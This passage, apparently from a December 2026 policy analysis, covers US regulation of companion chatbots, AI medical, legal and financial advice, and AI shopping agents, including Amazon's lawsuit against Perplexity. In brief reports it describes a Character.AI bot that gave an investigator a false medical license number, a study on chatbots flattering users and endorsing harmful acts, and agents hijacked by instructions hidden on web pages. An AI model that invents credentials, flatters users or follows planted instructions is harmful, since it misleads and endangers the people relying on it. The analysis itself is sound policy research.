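California defines companion chatbots mainly by what they do. The definition covers a system that gives humanlike responses, can meet "a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. Eichen and Leong conclude that a chatbot can qualify even if it wasn't designed for companionship, so the definition probably covers some general assistants.

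SB 243 has three exemptions, which Adam's Law keeps:

1. Bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity, research or technical help.
2. Video game characters that cannot discuss mental health, self-harm, sex or anything unrelated to the game.
3. Stand-alone voice assistants that do not sustain a relationship or tend to provoke an emotional response.

The word "only" limits the first exemption. If a teenager uses ChatGPT for homework and also tells it she is lonely, OpenAI cannot easily call ChatGPT a productivity tool. Adam's Law also exempts employers that provide a chatbot to their staff and colleges that provide one solely for education, though a student could confide in a college's chatbot just as easily as in ChatGPT.

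A company could also change the product by removing the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. The chatbot would then be harder to describe as sustaining a relationship, and users might become less emotionally dependent on it. New York's 2025 law is somewhat easier to avoid this way because, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains, its definition refers to retaining a user's history and starting conversations unprompted.

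The simplest way to avoid most of Adam's Law is to exclude children. The company must then check ages and publish a description of how it complies, but it has few other duties under the law. Calling an app adults-only while still letting teenagers in would be relabeling. To prevent this, California requires more than a box that users tick. An app can receive a user's age bracket from the phone's operating system. Under proposed state regulations, websites could not rely on self-declared ages but could use facial age estimation or government identification.

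Companies can also influence the definitions before they become law. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, an NPR investigation (McQue, 2026), found technology companies trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Fantasy sports companies similarly drafted a model bill that Virginia used. OpenAI acted more publicly in early 2026, when it and the advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots. They halted the effort after critics objected to a company writing its own rules, and one children's group said the measure had "numerous loopholes".

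Companies have legitimate reasons to want exemptions. The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an early version of New York's new law would cover tutoring tools, coding assistants and shopping assistants. Legislators later changed the definition to focus on AI companions, but *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) argues that it can still cover general assistants. Exempting homework helpers without also exempting general assistants that children treat as friends is difficult, because the same software can be both.

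### Congress and the attempts to override state laws

*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the House had passed the KIDS Act, which includes rules for chatbots, and Senate committees had approved the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act. Each bill will expire if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

Attempts to preempt state AI laws have made little progress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for federal legislation to override these laws, except for child safety protections. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports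 that EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then. As EPIC argues, an executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft bill that would preempt some state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft targeted state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Most companion laws regulate how companies offer a finished product, so they might have survived, though a company could have argued that the risk assessments in Adam's Law concern development. Trahan has since revised the proposal. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) found in early December that none of the three major federal bills on advanced AI would override stronger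 state laws.

AI companion companies have much weaker federal support than Kalshi, because no federal agency claims the kind of authority over chatbots that the CFTC claims over event contracts.

### The case against these laws

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, accepts that recent deaths show a need for regulation. But its report, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), argues that legislators are copying failed social media rules. Ambrose opposes age checks for every user, time limits, bans for all minors and rules that "scapegoat sycophancy" (chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users). Ambrose prefers parental controls, narrow safeguards for conversations about suicide, and a "child flag" that parents can turn on when they set up a device.

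California's system is closer to ITIF's proposal than the argument suggests, because it also relies on an age that someone enters when setting up a device. The main difference is that ITIF's flag is optional, so a child whose parents never turn it on would get the adult version. The families that most need protection may be the least likely to use optional controls.

On sycophancy, the Assembly committee cites a 2026 study in *Science* that found AI systems endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often than human respondents did. People also trusted the flattering systems more, which gives companies a commercial reason not to fix the problem. Even with evidence that flattery does harm, it is hard to define in a statute. Under New York's broad wording, a company could reasonably wonder whether its chatbot may tell a child that her essay is good. Justine Gluck of the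 Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that the wording leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

Another dispute is over which children need protection. In *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, a letter from a technology trade association, Sepe (2026) argued that New York should protect users under 13 instead of under 18, so that teenagers keep their access to information. That age limit would have excluded most of the young people in the known cases. Juliana Peralta, a Colorado girl whose family sued Character.AI, was 13, Setzer was 14, and Raine was 16.

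The evidence about harm is also limited. The committee's list of deaths and attacks consists largely of allegations, and a list of bad outcomes cannot show how often chatbots cause or prevent harm. OpenAI's data suggest that about 560,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, or about 0.07 percent, may show signs of psychosis or mania. Some of those people would have been ill anyway. The figure also includes adults, while the strictest rules protect only minors.

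TechNet, another trade association, made the best argument for waiting. Companies do not have to report data on crisis referrals under SB 243 until July 2027, so California wrote its second law, Adam's Law, before it could know whether the first one worked. Legislators could reply that waiting would leave children exposed to a danger they already had reason to take seriously. The legislators also avoided some of the overlap TechNet complained about, because Adam's Law replaces SB 243's rules for minors.

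### How companion chatbots compare with the seven cases

The seven features can be coded separately for specialist companion apps and general assistants:

| Feature | Companion apps | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting statute | no | no |
| Licensed rivals | no | no |
| Identifiable victims | minors | minors |
| Campaigning users | no | no |
| Public benefit | no | yes |
| Friendly higher government | no | no |
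| Separable harm | yes | yes |

Several of these codes are debatable. Companion apps may support lonely or isolated people, which would justify a "yes" for public benefit. The White House opposes many state AI laws, but it exempts child safety, so "no" is the better code here. Users have protested when companies changed or withdrew a chatbot they were attached to, but they mostly directed their protests at the companies, not officials.

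For the earlier products, the most accurate rule was based on whether users campaigned, and for AI companions it predicts a ban. The rule based on whether the harm can be separated from the rest of the product predicts a license, and so far it has been more accurate. Legislators have named particular dangers, such as encouragement of self-harm, and otherwise let companies keep selling companions. For children, some states have come close to a ban. E-cigarettes, whose victims were also mostly minors, were regulated in a similar way, with stricter rules for the young and continued sales to adults.

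For companion chatbots, the four dates are:

1. **Launch:** November 2017, when Luka released Replika to the public.
2. **First official action:** February 2023, when Italy restricted Replika.
3. **First binding rule:** May 2025, when New York enacted its law.
4. **Settled regime in most of the market:** not yet reached.

The lags from Replika's launch are a little over five years and seven and a half years, compared with medians of 28 and 40 months for the seven cases. But modern chatbots are far more capable and popular than the Replika of 2017. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, New York legislated within two and a half years, faster than the 40-month median. Ten more states then passed companion laws in the first eight months of 2026, a pace similar to that of the sweepstakes casino bans.

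### Forecasts

These forecasts date from December 6, 2026. All but the last run to the end of 2027.

| Event | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 states have companion laws, by the method Tobey and colleagues used | 75% | Ten states passed one in 2026, and legislators can copy them |
| Congress passes chatbot rules that protect minors | 20% | Both parties are interested, but the current bills are about to expire |
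| Congress overrides state companion rules for minors | 5% | The Senate rejected a moratorium almost unanimously, and even the White House exempted child safety |
| A federal judge blocks at least part of a state companion law | 50% | New York's limits on opinions and flattery invite a First Amendment challenge |
| A court rules on whether a general assistant is a companion chatbot under a state statute | 30% | Users can already sue under SB 243, but many cases settle |
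| OpenAI settles with the eight states or loses to them at trial | 20% | Meta took about three years to settle a similar case |
| Any state bans companion chatbots for adults by the end of 2028 | 2% | No state has done so, and the proposals focus on children |

The first forecast depends on continued support from both parties. *The Chatbot Moment* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) found that Democrats had introduced 53 percent of the 2026 chatbot bills it tracked and Republicans 46 percent. The Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) later counted nearly 126 bills in 37 states, which means many legislatures already have a bill to reintroduce. Governors could still slow the spread of these laws with vetoes, as Arizona's governor did with a chatbot bill in 2026.

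The forecast about a federal judge is the least certain. The judge in the Setzer case rejected a free speech defense, but that case was a lawsuit over a death, not a challenge to a law restricting in advance what chatbots may say. The Assembly committee's staff think the state can restrict an AI system's output because no human chose the words. They rely partly on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that constitutional protection may weaken when software makes the choices. No other justice joined that opinion, so a district judge could easily disagree with the staff.

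## AI advice on health, law and money

People ask chatbots about chest pains, custody disputes and retirement savings. A doctor, lawyer or financial adviser generally needs a license to answer such questions for pay, so chatbot developers describe the answers as information, not advice. OpenAI, for example, launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 with a notice that it was not meant for diagnosis or treatment. The company's usage policies forbid tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved.

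### Where information becomes advice

Medical advice can fall under both state licensing and FDA device rules. States also prohibit the unauthorized practice of law, which usually means applying the law to a particular person's situation, but anyone may publish general legal guidance. In 1967 New York's highest court let Norman Dacey keep selling *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of legal forms and instructions, because he was not advising any particular reader.

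The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 makes a similar distinction. Most people paid to advise others about securities must register, but the act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications with a general and regular circulation. Christopher Lowe lost his registration after criminal convictions but kept publishing investment newsletters. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the exclusion covered him because he sent every subscriber the same commentary rather than advice tailored to individual portfolios.

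A chatbot developer, like a publisher, offers everyone the same product. But when a user enters her age, savings and debts and asks what to invest in, the reply is closer to a consultation than to the newsletter in Lowe v. SEC. The developer can still argue that nobody pays it specifically for investment advice, especially if the chatbot is free.

### Wellness apps and medical devices

Health apps can use a more specific label, "general wellness." In 2016 Congress removed software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" from the definition of a medical device, as long as it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on January 6, explains how the agency applies this exemption and a broader policy of leaving low-risk wellness products alone. A product qualifies for the broader policy if the company intends it only for general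 wellness and it poses little risk to safety.

Whether the policy covers an app depends heavily on what the company claims. The policy can cover an app that is marketed for managing stress, or for tracking sleep and exercise in a way that "may help living well with anxiety". It no longer applies if the company claims that the same app helps treat an anxiety disorder. The *Sottera* ruling on e-cigarettes similarly made a product's legal category depend on how the company described it.

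The guidance also excludes some products because of what they do. A product that gives treatment guidance meant to direct medical care falls outside the policy, even if its advertising never mentions disease. A chatbot that told users to change their dose of a drug might be excluded for this reason. But the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the guidance does not specifically address AI products, and that how it applies to generative AI remains unclear. The guidance is also nonbinding, and the FDA issued it without seeking public comment, according to the National Law Review (2026).

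A company that offers treatment faces a heavier regulatory burden than one that says little about what its chatbot is for. Woebot, a therapy chatbot launched in 2017, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder blamed the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorization. People could still discuss their depression with ChatGPT, although OpenAI had never applied for FDA authorization to offer it as a treatment.

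### State laws on AI therapy

States have been stricter about therapy because they already license counselors. Utah legislated first, in 2025, and let mental health chatbots keep operating if they disclosed that they were AI and protected users' data. In June, Nevada prohibited AI providers from claiming that their systems can deliver professional mental health care and set civil penalties of $15,000 (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2025). In August, Illinois barred chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental illness. Therapists there may still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling (Marketplace, 2025).

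*5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists Tennessee, Maine, Colorado, Vermont and Rhode Island as the next to act. Rhode Island's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the other four are already in force. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists the same five plus Illinois and Nevada. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight mental health chatbot laws, including Utah's and Delaware's but not Colorado's. Several companion chatbot laws also forbid bots from claiming professional status.

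State bans on AI therapy take two forms. Tennessee prohibits AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals, so a company could comply by calling its AI therapist a coach. Maine and Vermont prohibit AI from providing therapy at all, which is harder to avoid by renaming the product.

Even the broader laws leave some products uncovered. Illinois exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. Newsday reported that many of the state laws do not cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, because their developers do not explicitly market them for therapy. Some developers of specialized apps blocked users in states with bans, while others waited for more legal clarity. The laws may thus push users from apps designed for mental health toward general chatbots.

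### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has also tried licensing. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for a company that agrees to supervision, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. In January 2026 the office let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs that treat chronic conditions. At first, a physician must approve every renewal. If the results are good, physicians will review renewals only after the AI has issued them, and later they will check a random sample.

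Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the pilot's first five months. For every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72. The first physician agreed with roughly 66 of those and wanted more information about the rest. After a second physician's review, about two remained in doubt. The AI referred the other 28 to a physician, and physicians considered about nine of those referrals overly cautious. The results are encouraging, but the physicians worked for Doctronic and the sample was small. Utah has started an independent review.

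In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the program only after it was live. It argued that a refill is a chance to adjust doses and catch side effects, and recommended suspending the program immediately. The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that physicians were still checking every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. It also suggested that the board members had sidestepped the state's open meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

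A second company, Nolla Health, began issuing first-time prescriptions for acne in the fall. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Nolla's system looks at facial images and clinical data, can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and does not handle severe acne. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, physicians review the prescriptions daily after the AI issues them, and then review a weekly sample. This time the company worked with the state's medical board before launch.

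Nolla gave up some common legal protections in return. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company's terms of service from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. It also bars Nolla from selling patients' data or implying that the state endorses the company. Nolla can no longer tell a patient that the output was only information, because a prescription has legal effect.

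Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's software might be a medical device requiring FDA review, and asked whether federal law lets an AI prescribe at all.

### 23andMe and the FDA

The genetic testing company 23andMe went through a similar dispute a decade earlier. In November 2007 it began selling a mail-in saliva test that reported customers' risk of various diseases, and it described the results as information, not medical advice. In June 2008 California sent 23andMe and a dozen other companies cease-and-desist letters for operating without the required laboratory license, which 23andMe obtained that summer. The FDA told the company in 2010 that it considered the test a medical device.

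On November 22, 2013, the FDA sent a warning letter instructing 23andMe to stop selling its genetic test until it had authorization. The agency worried that a false result for a breast cancer gene could lead a woman to have unnecessary surgery, and that customers might change their drug doses without seeing a doctor. It also complained that, after more than a dozen meetings, the company had stopped communicating with it while starting a television advertising campaign. A warning letter does not have the force of a final order, but 23andMe stopped giving new customers health reports within two weeks. It continued to sell ancestry results and raw genetic data, which customers could take to other websites for interpretation.

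The FDA then authorized the health reports a few at a time. It cleared a test for carriers of Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder, in February 2015, and reports on the risk of ten diseases in April 2017. The company had to show that the results were accurate and that ordinary customers could understand them. The first official action came seven months after launch, the first binding decision after about seven years, and a settled regime after nine and a half years.

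23andMe got authorization because the harm could be separated from the rest of its product and because the FDA could check its claims. A laboratory can test whether a customer carries a gene variant. A general chatbot has no fixed list of answers, so the FDA could not check it the same way. Nolla's system is much closer to 23andMe's product, since it chooses from a short list that physicians can evaluate in advance. The precedent suggests that narrow medical products can be licensed, but it gives little indication of how the FDA would license a chatbot that answers anything.

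### Lawsuits over unlicensed practice

DoNotPay started in 2015 as a tool for contesting parking tickets and later advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused it of never testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. An order that became final in early 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. The order also bars it from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The commission polices deception and does not license lawyers, so the company could keep selling its service under a more modest description.

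A lawsuit in Illinois accuses OpenAI of, among other things, practicing law without a license. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with an insurer, Nippon Life, in January 2024. A year later her lawyer told her she could not reopen the case. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her distrust, and that she fired the lawyer and used the chatbot to file dozens of meritless motions. Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026 for $300,000 in losses and $10 million in punitive damages. In May, OpenAI asked the judge to end the case, arguing that people who misuse ChatGPT are responsible for what they file (Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026)).

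The case was still pending in October. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, notes that Nippon sued under a law written for unlicensed individuals instead of the newer 1917 Illinois statute against corporations providing legal services, which looks like the obvious fit. Nippon is also an awkward plaintiff because licensing laws mainly protect clients from incompetent advisers, and Nippon was the opponent of the person who received the advice.

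In a simpler case, the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on May 1, alleges that a Character.AI bot called Emilie practiced medicine illegally. A state investigator told the bot that he felt sad and empty. Emilie mentioned depression, said it could assess whether medication would help, and gave him a false Pennsylvania license number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times. Under the statute, the state can seek a court order without showing that anyone was hurt.

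Characters on five sites besides Character.AI also supplied false license numbers, according to *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose* (White, 2026). But false credentials are much easier to prohibit than advice. If Pennsylvania wins, companies could stop their bots from claiming licenses and still let them discuss symptoms.

Ordinary injury lawsuits may constrain the advice itself more. A Florida pastor sued OpenAI in 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). He needs to show that the advice was defective or careless and that it caused the delay, but the court doesn't have to decide whether a chatbot can practice medicine.

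### Why robo-advisers registered

Automated investment advisers, or robo-advisers, ask customers about their goals and finances and then choose and manage a portfolio for them. Betterment, one of the first, opened to the public in 2010 as a registered investment adviser. The SEC regulated robo-advisers under existing law, including a 2002 rule that let internet-only advisers register with it instead of with each state. In 2017 its staff published guidance on how robo-advisers should meet their duties, such as collecting enough information to give suitable advice. In 2018 the SEC fined the robo-adviser Wealthfront $250,000 for false statements about a tax strategy.

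These companies managed customers' money, so they could hardly have described their service as information. They could also register as companies. Medical and law licenses generally go to people who have completed years of training, and a company like DoNotPay could not have taken the bar exam. Most states also do not let a company owned by nonlawyers practice law. This difference probably explains much of the reason robo-adviser companies accepted their regulator while companies offering legal and medical chatbots have relied on disclaimers. Utah's pilots reduce the difference in medicine by letting companies apply for permission.

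### Organized professions and a billion users

Doctors, lawyers and therapists have more influence over these disputes than taxi companies had over Uber. They sit on licensing boards, and judges, who are lawyers, largely control who may practice law. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to Utah's medical board in June to urge stronger safeguards. Professional interests can also openly shape legislation. Illinois said its therapy law would protect the jobs of behavioral health providers as well as patients, according to MindSite News' *AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois* (2025).

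Legislators cannot ban a general chatbot such as ChatGPT as they might ban a therapy app, because most people who ask it about health also use it for other things. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, and OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked it about health and wellness. Legislators would have to make it refuse certain questions, and someone would have to decide whether "my landlord kept my deposit, what can I do?" is a request for legal information or legal advice.

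The professions have lost a similar dispute before. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas ruled that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in legal documents, amounted to practicing law without a license. Within months the Texas legislature in effect wrote the information label into law by exempting such software if it carried a clear notice that it was no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court threw out the ruling.

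So far, ChatGPT's users have not needed to campaign. If a state ordered chatbots to stop answering health questions, OpenAI could tell every user there within hours, as Uber did in New York. But it might not, because it could add a disclaimer or block some answers without losing its main business. The professions are therefore more likely to get laws on professional titles and specialized products than to stop general chatbots from giving advice.

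### Free speech and access to help

Companies and users can argue that advice is protected speech. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to treat speech by professionals as a separate category with weaker protection. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for a retired Texas veterinarian whom the state had punished for advising pet owners online without examining their animals. But Upsolve, a nonprofit that wanted to train nonlawyers to advise people facing debt collection suits, fared less well in another appeals court in 2025. The court found that New York's licensing rule did not target particular messages, so the state had a lighter burden in defending it.

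States can reply that they are regulating a service, and that speech is only the means by which therapists and lawyers deliver it. Their legal position is strongest when they prohibit false claims, because the First Amendment does not protect an invented license number, whether it comes from a chatbot or a person. A law that forbids an AI from having a therapeutic conversation is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

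The argument that AI gives people access to help they otherwise lack is stronger in practice. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems. Many already use AI instead. Kalish cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in over 18 percent of court filings by people without lawyers. Therapists are also in short supply. In Heinz and colleagues' 2025 trial of a therapy chatbot called Therabot, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51 percent among participants diagnosed with it.

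That trial compared Therabot with a waiting list rather than a human therapist, and the researchers monitored the conversations. It is good evidence for using a purpose-built chatbot under supervision, which several of the new state laws prohibit, but weak evidence for asking ChatGPT for help. Some people who take a chatbot's advice also have an alternative. Dela Torre, for example, had a lawyer who, according to Nippon, had told her the truth.

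### Coding the three fields

| Feature | Health | Law | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting statute | yes | yes | yes |
| Licensed rivals | yes | yes | yes |
| Identifiable victims | no | no | no |
| Campaigning users | no | no | no |
| Public benefit | yes | yes | yes |
| Friendly higher government | no | no | no |
| Separable harm | yes | yes | yes |

The codes for health, law and money are identical, although officials have treated the three fields differently. The table doesn't show whether a company can hold the license itself, which seems to matter.

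Some codes could change. Health would get a "yes" for identifiable victims if it included the deaths that lawmakers have linked to companion chatbots. The White House's exemption for child safety laws would not cover a ban on AI therapy for adults, and a federal lawsuit against such a ban would justify a "yes" for friendly higher government.

Users have not campaigned in any of the three fields, which predicts a ban in each. Seven states have banned specialized therapy chatbots, but the SEC has licensed robo-advisers from the start. Separable harm predicts a license, which fits robo-advisers, 23andMe and the Utah pilots. Neither feature predicts how officials have treated general chatbots, which they have mostly tolerated.

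Utah's 2025 law came about eight years after Woebot's launch, and the Federal Trade Commission acted nine years after DoNotPay's launch. Both lags are far longer than the 28-month median for the seven main cases, but measured from ChatGPT's release they are only about two to two and a half years.

### Forecasts

These forecasts date from December 6, 2026, and run to the end of 2027.

| Event | Probability | Main reason |
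|---|---|---|
| At least 12 states ban AI therapy chatbots, by the method Ruder used | 55% | Five states acted in 2026, and most legislatures meet in 2027 |
| The judge dismisses Nippon's unlicensed-practice claim | 65% | Nippon was not the chatbot's user and chose the less suitable statute |
| A court order or settlement stops Character.AI's bots from claiming Pennsylvania medical licenses | 70% | The false claim is easy to prove and fairly easy to prevent |
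| A court enters final judgment that a general chatbot's developer practiced law or medicine without a license | 3% | Few such cases exist, and appeals or settlements would probably come first |
| A state other than Utah lets AI issue or renew prescriptions without a physician's prior approval | 35% | Doctronic has talked to Arizona regulators, and Texas and Wyoming have similar waiver programs |
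| Utah lets Nolla keep prescribing after its pilot ends on October 5, 2027 | 65% | The agreement allows for extensions, and the treatments are low-risk |
| A federal judge blocks a state AI therapy law on free speech grounds | 12% | The argument is plausible, but specialized apps have limited money for lawsuits |
| The SEC sues a general chatbot's developer for giving investment advice without registering | 2% | Advice is a small part of the product, and the agency has been loosening its policies elsewhere |

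Both prescription forecasts depend partly on the FDA. If it decided these systems were medical devices needing authorization, no state could waive the requirement, and a pilot might have to stop even if its patients were doing well.

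## AI agents that buy, trade and act for users

A chatbot that recommends a printer leaves the user to decide whether to buy it, but an AI agent can log in to the store, pick a printer and pay for it. A mistake can cost the user money before they notice, and it may harm people who never agreed to deal with the agent. No US regulator licenses shopping assistants as such, and Amazon has so far caused more trouble for the companies selling these agents than officials have.

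### One purchase, step by step

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. A user might tell the Assistant to buy a box of printer paper on Amazon for under $40.

Suppose a shopper is logged in to Amazon when she asks Perplexity's Assistant to buy something for her. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that Perplexity says users' passwords stay on their devices. The Assistant sends screenshots of each page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Amazon's terms, which she accepted when she opened her account, prohibit unauthorized agents, so she may already be breaking them. The Assistant then misreads a listing and orders ten boxes for $400 on her saved card.

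A user probably has to honor an order that her AI agent places. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can be valid even if an "electronic agent" helped form it, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person the contract binds. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, has similar rules. Its 1999 drafting comments say that people are generally responsible for the results of the tools they use, but that courts could adapt the definition of "electronic agent" if AI made such agents autonomous.

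The uniform act lets an individual cancel some orders if they made a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. This might cover a shopper who mistypes a quantity on an automated website, but it does not clearly cover one whose own agent orders too much.

Her bank may not help either. If she paid by debit card, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits her losses from unauthorized payments. But a payment generally counts as authorized if she gave someone else the means to make it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. She either made the payment herself, if the Assistant is her tool, or gave Perplexity the means to make it, if the Assistant is Perplexity's service. Either way, she bears the loss unless Amazon accepts a return or she persuades Perplexity to pay. She would have a stronger claim if a criminal had hijacked the agent with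 instructions hidden on a web page.

Technology companies are trying to create better evidence of what users authorized. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed "mandates" that record what an agent may buy. If a user signed a $40 limit and her agent spent $400, the mandate would help her prove that the agent exceeded her instructions, but someone would still have to decide who pays the extra $360.

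### Tool, bot, broker, payment service or legal agent

Each description of an agent brings in different rules:

| Label | Main rules | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The user's tool | Electronic-agent clauses | The user must honor its orders |
| A bot | Website terms and computer-access law | The website can exclude it |
| A broker or adviser | Securities registration | The developer needs to register and meet conduct rules |
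| A payment service | State money-transfer licenses and federal payment rules | The developer needs licenses and must handle payment errors |
| A legal agent | The common law of agency | The developer owes the user loyalty and obedience |

Perplexity has used two of these descriptions. In a blog post quoted by CX Dive, it defended the right to have "an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf". In court, it called the Assistant "mere computer software" with no intent apart from the user's. The first description sounds better to customers, but human employees and agents owe duties to the people they work for, which software cannot do. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, says a computer program cannot be a legal agent.

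A company, however, can be an agent. If courts treated Perplexity itself as the shopper's agent, it could not secretly take money from merchants to favor their products and might owe her the $360.

The broker label matters most for agents that trade. A company in the business of carrying out securities trades for others generally has to register with the SEC, and one that is paid to choose investments may have to register as an adviser, as robo-advisers did. The developer of an agent that places orders through a customer's existing brokerage account can argue that the brokerage firm carries out the trades and the customer chooses them. The claim that the customer chooses them is weak if the customer only told the agent to make money.

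Regulators have mostly issued warnings. In December 2025 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokerage firms, described the risks of agents that act without human approval, exceed their authority or make decisions that are hard to trace, but it did not create a new rule. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began a review in January 2026 of how AI, including agents, could change retail finance.

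Developers can more easily avoid being labeled payment companies. A company that collects customers' money and forwards it to merchants may need a license in almost every state, but a developer can avoid holding the money by having its agent use a card the customer has already saved at the store.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Before Perplexity released its Comet agent, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), sent on October 31, accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and demanded that the agent identify itself. Days later, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' Amazon accounts, but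 the order was on hold during the appeal.

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, which the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) describes as the first appeal to address whether an AI agent's browsing counts as unauthorized "access". Judge Smith reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and that Perplexity's Assistant is a tool, not a person. He concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, because the user's browser communicates with Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers never do so directly.

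Smith added that courts should read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Amazon's reading might even make customers guilty of helping Perplexity commit a crime. He also thought Amazon had offered weak evidence of harm, because its expert had connected only one security risk to a shopping website, and that site was not Amazon.

Amazon's best argument was that Perplexity's servers direct the agent's steps. An analysis of control like the one in the 2015 Uber order might have helped Amazon. Smith left that possibility open by not deciding whether Perplexity could control an agent so closely that Perplexity itself gained access. As the technology improves and users give agents vaguer instructions and longer tasks, it will be harder to say that the user is directing each action, so the tool label could become less convincing.

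The ruling also left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service and did not address whether Perplexity could be liable for harm the Assistant causes. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

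On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a new agent from Meta, the day before. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that the details go into secure storage and that the agent can use them without seeing them.

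Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. A store also needs to recognize agents to protect its customers from careless ones. But if every agent had to identify itself, large stores could shut out competitors' agents and keep their own. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* notes that Amazon has tested a "Buy For Me" feature that shops on other companies' websites. In August 2025, Amazon also told bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to stay off its own sites.

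### When an agent harms someone else

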